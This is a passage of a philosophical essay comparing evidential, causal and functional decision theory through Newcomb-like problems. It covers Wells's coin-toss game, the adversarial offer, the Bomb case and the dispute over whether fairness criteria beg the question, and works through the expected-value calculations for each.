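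To turn the argument from riches against EDT, Wells needed a game in which everyone has equal opportunity and followers of EDT still end up poorer than followers of CDT. He started from the fact that EDT's followers would pay not to see inside box B. If players may look for free or pay a fee not to look, and the predictor is right 90% of the time, a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000. This game doesn't yet meet his needs, because after paying a smaller fee she is still richer on average than a follower of CDT, who looks for free and takes both boxes.

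His solution, Newcomb Coin Toss, adds a predictor and a light to the game that Watson and Dudley played:

1. A fair coin determines whether the box holds the $6,000 check or the $4,000 invoice.
2. The predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
3. The predictor turns the light on or off, following the rule below.
4. The player either looks at the light or pays $2,000 not to look.
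5. The player buys the box or takes it for free.

| | Predictor expects her to buy | Predictor expects her to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the check | a coin toss decides | light on |
| Box holds the invoice | light off | a coin toss decides |

Buying never improves what is in the box, so it always costs the player $3,000. But after she sees the light, buying can be evidence that the contents are better.

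Suppose the predictor is never wrong and a follower of EDT sees the light on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and the light comes on for an expected buyer only if the box holds the check. Buying would therefore gain her $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that instead. In that case the light was certain to come on if the box held a check and had a 50% chance of coming on if it held an invoice, so the probability of a check is two-thirds. Taking the box for free is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667, which is less than $3,000, so she buys.

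She also buys if the light is off. Taking the box for free would then mean that it certainly holds the invoice, so she would lose $4,000. Buying would leave a one-third chance of the check, so her average result would be 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667.

An appendix to Wells's paper repeats the calculation for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The light then comes on for a buyer in two ways. Either the predictor expected her to buy and the light came on (0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475), or it wrongly expected her to take the box for free and the light came on (0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075). About 97% of the buyers who see the light on are in the first group and certainly have the check. The others have it two-thirds of the time. Overall, a buyer who sees the light on has a 99.02% chance of the check, which makes buying worth $2,902. The other figures come from the same method:

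| What she sees and does | Perfect predictor | 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Light on, buys | $3,000 | $2,902 |
| Light on, takes it for free | $2,667 | $2,678 |
| Light off, buys | −$3,667 | −$3,678 |
| Light off, takes it for free | −$4,000 | −$3,902 |

The appendix rounds the probabilities and gets $2,900, $2,700, −$3,700 and −$3,900, which doesn't affect the ranking. With the exact figures, EDT favours buying by $224 whichever way the light is set. The result requires a predictor that is at least about 96.8% accurate. Below that, EDT recommends taking the box for free after looking, and the case against it no longer holds.

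At the earlier stage, a follower of EDT who understands all this knows that she will buy if she looks. Before she sees the light, the check is 50% likely whatever she does, so looking and then buying has an expected payoff of −$2,000. If she pays the fee, she will have no reason to buy, and she can expect $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. She pays. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free, because buying would cost him $3,000 whatever the box holds. On average,

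- *EDT:* 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = −$1,000
- *CDT:* 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000

The coin gives both of them the check half the time, and the predictor never touches the contents of the box. The game also passes the swap test, since the payoff depends only on chance and the player's policy. In both respects it resembles XOR blackmail. If a follower of FDT compared whole policies, as she does with transparent boxes, she too would look and take the box for free, so she would earn as much as a follower of CDT.

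A defender of EDT might say that its followers lose only because they can't make binding commitments. If a follower of EDT could commit in advance to look and then take the box for free, she would do so and average $1,000. Wells agrees, but replies that CDT's followers can't bind themselves in this game either. Since neither group can make binding commitments, that inability can't be why one does better.

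### Ahmed's reply and an earlier bet on baseball

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse with the same opportunities. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, explains this objection in terms of evidence. When deciding whether to pay the fee, a follower of EDT expects to buy the box if she looks, while a follower of CDT expects to take it for free. They have different evidence about what looking will lead to, so they face different choices. A follower of CDT who expected to convert to EDT before the second stage would pay the fee too.

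Ahmed also claims that Wells's example contains four possible decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. One way to get this result is to consider each point of choice separately. Among people who have seen the light on, buyers average $3,000 and the rest average $2,667. Among people who have seen it off, buyers lose $3,667 and the rest lose $4,000. After paying the fee, everyone takes the box for free. At the first stage, followers of both theories would make the same decision about the fee if they had the same expectations about their later choices.

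Taken separately, these comparisons hide how often each kind of player sees each light. With a perfect predictor, the light is on for only a quarter of the people who will buy, but for three-quarters of the people who won't. The averages over both lights are therefore

- *Look and buy:* 0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $3,667 = −$2,000
- *Look and take it for free:* 0.75 × $2,667 − 0.25 × $4,000 = $1,000

Buyers do better whichever light they see but much worse overall. Players who see the same light also don't have equal opportunities. When the light is on, a buyer always has the check, but someone who takes the box for free has it only two times in three. Ahmed accepts that EDT's followers typically have better opportunities in his four problems, so their success there isn't the kind of evidence Wells was looking for.

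The complaint about different expectations is harder to dismiss, but it may apply too widely. Weatherson points out that expectations also differ in Newcomb's problem, where followers of CDT think the opaque box is empty and followers of EDT think it is full. If that kind of difference makes a comparison unfair, the argument from riches fails against CDT too.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already tried to turn the argument against EDT in 2008, with a bet on baseball. The Yankees win 90% of a long series of games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

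A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 per game. Arntzenius argued that CDT recommends always betting on the Yankees, which would average +$0.70.

Ahmed and Price call the example "subtly incoherent". As Wells explains the problem, EDT's advice is judged from one point of view and its results from another. EDT favours betting on the Yankees before the predictor's announcement and on the Red Sox after it. Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better.

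Wells adds that CDT doesn't reliably recommend the Yankees either. It favours them only if the bettor thinks their chance of winning is above two-thirds. If she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should expect the Yankees to lose, so CDT favours the Red Sox. Followers of CDT and EDT would both pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, and both would then bet on the Yankees. Newcomb Coin Toss avoids this difficulty because buying the box costs $3,000 more than taking it, whatever the player believes about herself.

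### Two ways to compare long runs

Gallow has Erica and Chloe write their standards of comparison as formulas. Let *K* stand for a circumstance, such as box B being full, and *V*(*A*, *K*) for the payoff of act *A* in that circumstance. Now imagine a long series of rounds in which someone always chooses act *B*. The average payoff that act *A* would have in those rounds is

*R*(*A* | *B*) = the sum, over every *K*, of Pr(*K* | *B*) × *V*(*A*, *K*).

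Pr(*K* | *B*) is the probability of the circumstance given that the agent chooses *B*. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the formula gives:

| | In the one-boxer's long run | In the two-boxer's long run |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

When there are two options, *A* and not-*A*, the proposals are

- *Erica:* choosing *A* is irrational if and only if *R*(*A* | *A*) is less than *R*(not-*A* | not-*A*).
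- *Chloe:* choosing *A* is irrational if and only if *R*(*A* | *A*) is less than *R*(not-*A* | *A*).

Erica compares what each player earns in the long run that the player's own choice indicates. The one-boxer earns $990,000 and the two-boxer earns $11,000, so she condemns two-boxing. Chloe compares both options within the same long run, so that the opportunities are equal. In the one-boxer's long run, taking both boxes would have earned $991,000 instead of $990,000, so she condemns one-boxing. In the two-boxer's long run, taking one box would have earned $1,000 less, so she doesn't object to two-boxing.

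In another game, every option is irrational by Chloe's standard. The player must open either a black door or a white door, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door it expects the player not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages 0.2 × $100 = $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in the same rounds. Opening the black door is therefore irrational by Chloe's standard, and the same calculation makes opening the white door irrational too.

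Chloe tries to fix this by evaluating strategies that give each door some probability. If she opens each door half the time, the money is behind each door half the time, so she averages $50, and no other strategy seems to do better. But Erica points out that the predictor can also foresee which door Chloe will pick, so Chloe will average only $20. The $50 figure assumes that her choices are unpredictable, and she knows they aren't. She can't treat everyone as predictable either, because asking how someone who chose differently would have done against the same forecasts means imagining someone whom the predictor would mostly get wrong.

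Chloe then gives up trying to put both players in the same long run. She allows each player to be judged in their own, but asks how much money they wasted there instead of how much they ended up with. The amount that *A* squanders is

*S*(*A*) = *R*(not-*A* | *A*) − *R*(*A* | *A*),

and choosing *A* is irrational if it squanders more than the alternative does. Opening either door squanders $80 − $20 = $60, so both are allowed. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing squanders $1,000 and two-boxing squanders −$1,000, meaning that it earns $1,000 more than the alternative would have. Chloe concludes that rational people are the ones who create the most wealth with their choices, and that the wealth the world hands them is irrelevant.

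Followers of this theory can end up richer than followers of EDT. In a game from Weatherson, a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. It hasn't seen the coin, but it has accurately forecast what she would announce after each result. If her announcement gives it no information about the coin, or surprises it, it guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

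| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she were the sort of person who says "Up" on tails as well, the demon would guess at random and she would average 34. A follower of the version of CDT that Gallow defends says "Up", because "Up" has a bigger advantage when the demon expects "Up" (34 against 22) than "Down" has when it expects "Down" (44 against 40). Over both results of the coin toss,

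- *EDT:* 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 44 = 42
- *Gallow's version of CDT:* 0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 34 = 127

This isn't a case of equal opportunity in Wells's sense. The follower of EDT earns more on tails. She falls behind on heads, where both players say "Up" but the demon can read only her announcement. The difference between her 40 and her rival's 220 depends on what the demon expected her to do on tails. Weatherson doesn't use this game to argue for Gallow's theory, and he notes that if the 400 were less than 60, EDT's followers would be richer, although neither theory's advice would change. He concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently rely on the argument from riches.

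Following Chloe's measure can also leave people poorer. In Gallow's envelope game, envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expects the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10 when they could have had $20, so they squander $10. People who take Y get $20 when X would have averaged $90, so they squander $70. Chloe therefore recommends X and accepts that rational people predictably earn less in this game, which Erica calls silly.

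Erica's objection is stronger here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds box B empty could not have got the million by choosing differently at that point, but someone who takes an empty envelope X could have had the $20, whatever the predictor expected.

### The Adversarial Offer

In the envelope game, a follower of CDT only misses out on extra money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game in which she loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted the buyer would not buy. Both of them know that the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time.

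A follower of CDT treats the contents as fixed. Whatever the seller expected, at least one box is full, so the probabilities that B1 is full and that B2 is full add up to at least 100%. This means at least one box has a 50% or better chance of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 on average and costs $1, so she buys it and expects to gain at least $0.50.

But the box she buys is full only if the seller's forecast was wrong, which happens 25% of the time. On average,

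- *V*(buy a box) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25
- *V*(decline) = $0

The buyer would agree with the first figure as soon as she had paid, because her purchase is evidence that the box is empty. Followers of EDT and other theories that recommend one-boxing decline both boxes. The game passes the swap test if the seller is equally accurate about everyone.

A buyer who chose by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would find $3 half the time and make a profit on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better, and the seller can discourage coin-tossing by emptying the boxes when she sees it. She could also make money with less than 75% accuracy. If she predicted 60% of buyers correctly, she could put $2.40 in the boxes instead of $3, and a follower of CDT would still expect to gain at least $0.20 but would lose $0.04 on average. People can be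 predictable even when they are trying not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

Could a follower of CDT blame unequal opportunity for this loss? Suppose that whenever the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two possible forecasts. The table shows what each option would have paid on average to people who made each choice:

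| People who | Buying B1 would pay | Buying B2 would pay | Declining would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
| buy B2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| decline | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

People who decline usually have two full boxes in front of them, while people who buy usually have one. But the decliners don't take any of that money, so this difference in opportunity can't explain why they end up richer. They end up richer entirely because they keep their $1, and the buyer could have kept hers in every circumstance. She therefore can't blame unequal opportunities, as Green rightly can in Bluecomb and as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Even by Chloe's original standard, which compares options within the same long run, the buyer should have declined.

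A follower of CDT can reply that the same standard also condemns declining, since the decliner turns down a box worth far more than $1. This is true, and Chloe had the same difficulty with the two doors. Her later measure doesn't clearly help the buyer either. If we extend it to three options by comparing each with its best alternative, buying squanders about $1.88 and declining about $1.63. The order reverses if the seller's mistakes about buyers are always to expect them to buy the other box, because buying then squanders only $1.50. It would be odd if the rationality of a purchase that loses $0.25 on average depended on which mistakes the seller makes.

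Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the game as a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They contrast it with problems that simply reward a rival theory, where the loser cannot avoid doing worse. In this game, the CDT agent can walk away without losing anything, and other people have an incentive to make her the offer.

But the loss doesn't necessarily count against two-boxing. A causal decision theorist could use several probability distributions instead of one, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. She might then decline both boxes, because B1 is probably empty under one distribution and B2 under another. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is $1,000 better under every distribution.

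Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a two-stage version of their game. On Monday, the seller makes her forecast and then offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A follower of CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20, although she could refuse both offers and lose nothing. The arguments about the follower of EDT who pays $2,000 not to see the light apply to her as well. She can't blame an inability to bind herself, since followers of EDT can't bind themselves either and they keep their money. If Ahmed is right that different expectations about the second stage make the comparison unfair, this excuses her $0.20 loss as well as the $2,000 one, but not the $0.25 she loses on average in the original game, where she makes only one choice.

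## Whether the fairness restriction begs the question

FDT's defenders count losses in Newcomb's problem against CDT because they consider the problem fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on how agents behave in it. Causalists, who side with CDT, can reply that this definition of fairness already favors FDT. Schwarz made that reply in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper that he wrote as a referee for a philosophy journal and later published. The draft he read defined a problem as fair if the outcome depended only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand".

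Schwarz asked in what sense the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour. If it means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT's followers will often do better than FDT's. If it means that the outcome would have been different had the agent behaved differently, causalists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT's followers do better in many fair problems, but he thought it was "tailored to FDT".

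We can write the charge as an argument:

1. FDT's defenders count a loss against a theory when the payoff depends only on the agent's policy.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on her policy partly through a forecast, which her act can't change.
3. Counting a loss there against CDT therefore treats the forecast as something she answers for when she chooses.
4. Causalists deny that she answers for anything her act doesn't cause.
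5. FDT's defenders have given no reason for holding her answerable that causalists would have to accept.
6. So their argument against CDT assumes what it is supposed to prove.

### A causalist definition of fairness

Causalists can't call a problem unfair just because something outside the agent's control affects her payoff, since that would make every lottery unfair. A more workable standard is equal opportunity, which Watson and Dudley's coin game meets and Newcomb's problem doesn't. If an experimenter filled box B for half of the one-boxers and half of the two-boxers, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

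By this standard, CDT does at least as well as every rival on every fair one-off choice. If the circumstances are equally favourable to everyone and the agents' beliefs are accurate, CDT recommends the act with the highest average payoff in those circumstances, so followers of other theories can't do better. Causalists can therefore claim for CDT something very like what Yudkowsky and Soares hope to show for FDT.

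Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty with dominance. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing only if we hold the forecast fixed while changing the agent's act. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. If we keep the forecast matched to the act, as FDT does, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. If we compare average results given each act, as EDT does, then not smoking "dominates" smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

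| Theory | What stays fixed when we imagine a different act | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | everything the act doesn't cause | take both boxes | smoke |
| EDT | only what the act gives no evidence about | take one box | abstain |
| FDT | everything that doesn't depend on the output of her decision function | take one box | smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance isn't a neutral way to choose between theories, so they prefer to judge theories by how much utility they achieve in practice. But this requires deciding which agents to compare in which circumstances, and causalists and FDT's defenders disagree about that.

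Fairness is still less open to the charge of begging the question than dominance is, because the swap test compares different agents, each of whom is in the problem from the start, rather than one agent's act with what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. Causalists agree that the forecast might have been different if the predictor had been studying somebody else, so they can accept that Newcomb's problem passes the test. They reject the further step of counting the loss against CDT.

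### Acts or theories as the thing to test

Greene thinks the two sides disagree about what an experiment on rationality should vary. He uses James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday, a psychologist offers you a $1,000 bill. He says that last Friday he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. This version makes it very clear that refusing the bill can't change your bank balance.

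An experiment on acts starts on Monday and holds the balance fixed. Everyone who accepts the bill ends up $1,000 richer than if they had refused. An experiment on decision theories starts earlier, when people adopt their theories. These theories then affect the psychologist's predictions through ordinary causation, so people whose theory tells them to refuse usually get the million. Greene also describes an experiment suited to EDT, which records the average earnings of people who accept and people who refuse, without controlling for the deposit. It measures a correlation rather than a causal effect.

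| What the experiment measures | Better choice if you don't know your balance | Better choice if he tells you your balance first |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of acts | accept | accept |
| Correlation between acts and earnings | refuse | accept |
| Effects of decision theories | refuse | refuse |

Greene's proposal denies premise 3. We can count a loss against a theory without holding the agent answerable for the forecast when she chooses, because her theory helped cause the forecast even though her act didn't. A causalist has no reason to dispute the result of the experiment on theories, but she can deny that it shows which choice is rational. Greene thinks it does, on the grounds that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance. If we remove all differences in goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the people who do best should be the most rational. A causalist will reply that one difference in luck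 remains in the experiment, namely how much money was in the account on Monday.

*Why one-box?*, a dialogue on LessWrong, explains what a two-boxer might mean by "unfair". She agrees that one-boxers are the winning agents, but she credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. To her, Newcomb's problem is unfair because the winning agent doesn't make the winning decision. The dispute is about more than words, since, as one commenter pointed out, two-boxers think that someone facing real boxes should take both. Greene's distinction explains why each side is right about its own experiment, but it doesn't settle which experiment someone in front of the boxes should go by.

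Greene's proposal also covers fewer cases than FDT's defenders need. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, her theory can't have caused it. Greene says an experiment like this might test whatever produced the agent, but not her rationality. FDT still recommends taking one box if the predictor modelled her decision accurately. So a causalist could accept everything Greene says about theories and still refuse to count this loss against CDT.

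### Looking for a reason causalists must accept

Other replies deny premise 5 by offering causalists a reason to count the loss. One reply is that policy dependence is a neutral standard because it doesn't mention any theory. But the causalist's own standard, that circumstances must be equally favourable to everyone, doesn't mention a theory either. The two standards conflict on Newcomb's problem, so neutral wording isn't enough to choose between them.

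Some games that pass the swap test provide better evidence that it wasn't designed to favour FDT. Fiona loses the game against her own copy, and TDT's followers earn less than their rivals in drnickbone's box games. The charge of tailoring is more convincing against Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to excuse Fiona by comparing her result with Carl's against his own copy. This comparison makes sense only because her copy would have pressed the other button if her decision procedure had recommended it. Causalists reject this kind of justification in Newcomb's problem, so they have no more reason to accept it here.

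FDT's defenders can also say that every test of decision theories must exclude some problems, since otherwise a prize for following EDT would be evidence for EDT. This is true for anyone who uses earnings as evidence. But it only justifies excluding problems that pay people for following a theory, and doesn't show whether we should also exclude comparisons between people with different amounts in their boxes. A causalist might not use earnings as evidence. Schwarz points out that the standard theories also rest on general arguments, such as proofs that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must maximize expected utility.

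A more direct reply is that the causalist's comparison involves results that nobody could get. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other if they have enough time to search for a proof. Neither program's output causes the other's, so a causalist might say that one of them should have defected and taken advantage of the other. But no program can defect against a cooperating FairBot, because FairBot would then have proved something false.

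This is a good reason not to hold FairBot's cooperation fixed, but it applies less well to Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, where one two-boxer in a hundred gets $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that CDT and FDT both ask agents to imagine impossible things. Schwarz denies this about CDT. When a causalist imagines taking one box, she imagines that her decision procedure recommends it and that the predictor made a mistake, which is unlikely but possible.

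CDT itself gives a reason to treat predictors and lesions differently. Before the forecast, a follower of CDT would sign a contract to take one box, because this would make the million more likely, but she wouldn't sign a contract not to smoke, because it wouldn't make cancer less likely. Causalists have to accept this difference. But it concerns only what she should do before the forecast, as with the drug that makes her take one box.

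Yudkowsky and Soares, in turn, argue that two-boxers reason in a circle when they dismiss one-boxers' riches as a reward for irrationality. The same objection applies to two-boxers who support CDT by citing its record on problems that *they* consider fair.

### Choosing well and faring well

Schwarz accepts that people can be better off if they are irrational, as blackmail victims would be if everyone knew that they would refuse to pay. He then supposes that a victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. He thinks it would be insane to refuse, even though people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. His reason is that this victim is already being blackmailed, and refusing can't change that.

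To put numbers on this, suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but only one in ten million of those who would refuse. The average results are:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −$1 | −$0.10 |
| Only people who receive a threat | −$1 | −$1,000,000 |

Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should care about the average over everyone, at least when the difference results from the agent's own dispositions. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". On that test, he says, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. He admits he can't prove his test is better.

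Among people who receive a letter in XOR blackmail, payers do much better than refusers, yet CDT recommends refusing. Schwarz's test therefore can't simply compare people who end up facing the same choice. To favor refusing, it has to hold the termites fixed and compare what each option would do for the same person. That is CDT's own way of comparing acts, so Schwarz's test is no more neutral than FDT's.

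He also offers a case called Procreation, in which he thinks FDT's followers do not do better in any meaningful sense. A woman would be happier without children, but she thinks her father may have followed FDT when he faced the same choice. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, life with a child 60, and never existing 0. If there is a 50% chance that her father followed FDT, a recommendation against children is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, because if he had followed it too, she would never have been born. A recommendation to have a child is worth 60, so FDT recommends having one. A follower of CDT in her position stays childless and gets 100.

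If we compare only people already born, Procreation passes the swap test, because each person's payoff depends on her own choice. A defender of FDT could reply that the father is like Fiona's copy, since he follows FDT no matter who is choosing now, but that excuse again depends on what would have happened if FDT had recommended something else.

Schwarz adds that an engineer could get some of FDT's advantages without using FDT. A follower of CDT who would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and so will rarely receive a threat. This is useful advice for the engineer, but it involves changing what the agent wants, so it doesn't show which theory is best for someone who only wants to keep her money.

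### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) has a case in which following FDT can be fatal. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that she would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left one. If the prediction had been that she would take the left box, the predictor would have put no bomb in it. The predictor errs once in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

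*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) specifies that the forecast is about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Anyone who sees an empty left box can take it for free, so the policies differ only in how they respond to the bomb. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing *D* dollars, the average payoffs are

- *V*(take left despite the bomb) = −10⁻²⁴ × *D*
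- *V*(take right on seeing the bomb) = −(1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly −$100

If *D* is $10,000,000, the policy of taking the left box costs $10⁻¹⁷ on average. It is the better policy unless *D* is more than about $10²⁶. But once she sees the bomb, taking the left box costs her $10,000,000 and taking the right one costs $100.

FDT recommends the left box, while CDT and EDT recommend the right one. MacAskill says that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain what each option will give her should take the best one. Someone might object that she should never be completely certain there is a bomb, but he answers that a similar principle covers near-certainty.

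Bomb passes the swap test if a policy includes responses to rare observations, so FDT's defenders can't easily dismiss it as unfair. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends the left box and argues that this is correct, because people who would take it almost never see a bomb. It quotes the analogy of people who boarded a plane that later crashed. We shouldn't call them foolish, since we should judge them by what they knew when they boarded. But those passengers didn't know that the plane would crash, whereas the agent in Bomb can see the bomb, so she is more like someone who boards a plane after learning that it will crash.

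In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski offers a principle for deciding where a problem starts: anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and we should judge agents by how they do in that whole set-up. MacAskill's description gives the predictor's failure rate, so the set-up includes the cases where there is no bomb. Demski judges a policy by whether it has the highest expected utility before any observations, according to the beliefs that defined the problem.

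MacAskill objected that this test would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus. By your earlier beliefs, avocado still seems the better choice. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what you learn. If you had a 60% chance of preferring avocado, always choosing avocado would give you your favourite 60% of the time, while choosing whichever you turned out to prefer would give you your favourite every time.

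This answers the sandwich objection, and Demski's principle fixes the starting point without referring to a theory. But a causalist could agree that the principle is a good way to judge *agents* and still think that an agent looking at a bomb should choose based on what will happen to her now.

Some commenters defend taking the left box by saying that the person looking at the bomb may exist only in the predictor's simulation. One reader replied that whatever is happening to him is real. The defence also changes MacAskill's problem, in which the agent is certain about her situation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor both depend on her decision procedure. A causalist can accept this dependence but deny that it matters to what the agent should choose, so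 the argument relies on the claim in dispute.

### The best theory to follow

MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say clearly what is supposed to get the most utility. Sometimes they mean agents over their whole lives, sometimes the average over many rounds of one problem, and sometimes an expected value without saying when to calculate it. He distinguishes a standard of right action from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill regards CDT and EDT as standards for acts, and thinks the argument from utility mostly evaluates procedures. The best procedure for a human would probably be a collection of rough rules, since nobody can constantly calculate expected utilities.

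He suggests applying CDT to acts, characters and rules separately. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even when the right sort of person to be is a cooperator, for example because other people can recognize cooperators and are more willing to deal with them.

MacAskill thinks that comparing theories on "fair" problems is a weak argument unless someone can define fair problems and explain why they matter. Even with a definition, he says, calling FDT superior in the classic cases would beg the question, because each theory has its own account of expected utility. This goes a little too far, because one-boxers in Newcomb's problem average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000 whichever theory we use. The theories disagree about whether these averages show which choice was right.

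*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the purpose of FDT is to get the most utility over an agent's life, and that it doesn't matter if philosophers invented CDT for something else. This reply denies premise 3, as Greene does, and it doesn't beg the question if we want to know which theory to build into an agent. But a causalist can agree about what to build without changing her mind about which act is right.

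### The problems that fairness leaves out

Someone choosing a decision theory to build into an agent also has reason to care about unfair problems. Schwarz points out that if someone punishes FDT's followers by giving them only bad options, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows FDT. MacAskill similarly hopes his child wouldn't adopt FDT in a world that burned people at the stake for following it.

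Suppose an agent will meet either Newcomb's predictor, where FDT earns $979,000 more than CDT on average, or a persecutor who takes $5,000,000 from followers of FDT and nothing from anyone else. FDT is the better theory to build into the agent only if fewer than about 16% of these meetings are with the persecutor. Ignoring the persecutor because he is unfair could be an expensive mistake. Many ordinary predictors, such as those who judge people by their nationality, would also fail the swap test.

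*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that anyone can invent a punishment for any theory, and that the best theory shouldn't depend on what the world is like. This might be a good reason to ignore persecutors if we had no idea which theories they disliked. But an engineer who knows they dislike FDT should take that into account.

FDT's defenders therefore have difficulty using the fairness restriction for both purposes. If they want to know which agent to build, they can count the forecast without begging the question, but they must also count the unfair problems the agent is likely to meet. If they want to know which choice is rational, they can ignore the persecutor, but they need a reason that causalists would accept for counting the forecast. None of the replies to premise 5 gives such a reason for an agent who is already in front of the boxes.

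The charge of begging the question therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks CDT's losses in Newcomb's problem refute it simply because the problem passes a test of fairness. But the charge doesn't show that the test itself is biased, and it doesn't excuse every loss. Buyers in Oesterheld and Conitzer's game would have done better by declining even with the contents of the boxes held fixed, so a causalist can't dismiss their loss by saying that her critics have held her responsible for the seller's prediction.

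## Building a problem that a given procedure must lose

Anyone who can run a decision procedure, whether FDT or another, can build a game like "act differently from Fiona" around it. The game treats all players alike, so it passes the swap test, but that one procedure can't win it.

### The construction

Let *D* be a program that reads the description of a problem with two buttons and answers "left" or "right". The problem has these rules:

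1. Run *D* on the description of this problem.
2. If *D* answers "left", pay $1 for pressing right and nothing for pressing left.
3. If *D* answers "right", pay $1 for pressing left and nothing for pressing right.

No text can contain a complete quotation of itself, but it can contain instructions for producing one. The first rule can therefore work, even though it seems to require a description that contains itself. We start with rules that have a gap in them: "Take the text quoted here: ___. Write it out, with a quoted copy of it in its own gap. Run *D* on the result, and pay $1 for the button *D* doesn't choose." We then put a quoted copy of these rules in their gap. Anyone who follows the completed rules will write out those same completed rules and run *D* on them. The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, guarantees that we can let any program we write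 use its own text.

Of the two buttons, left and right, only the one that *D* would not press pays $1, so *D* gets nothing. *D*'s opposite, a program that runs *D* on whatever problem it faces and presses the other button, gets $1.

We can repeat the trick on the opposite. The new problem pays for the button that the opposite doesn't press, which is the one *D* presses:

| | Problem built from *D* | Problem built from *D*'s opposite |
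|---|---|---|
| *D* | $0 | $1 |
| *D*'s opposite | $1 | $0 |

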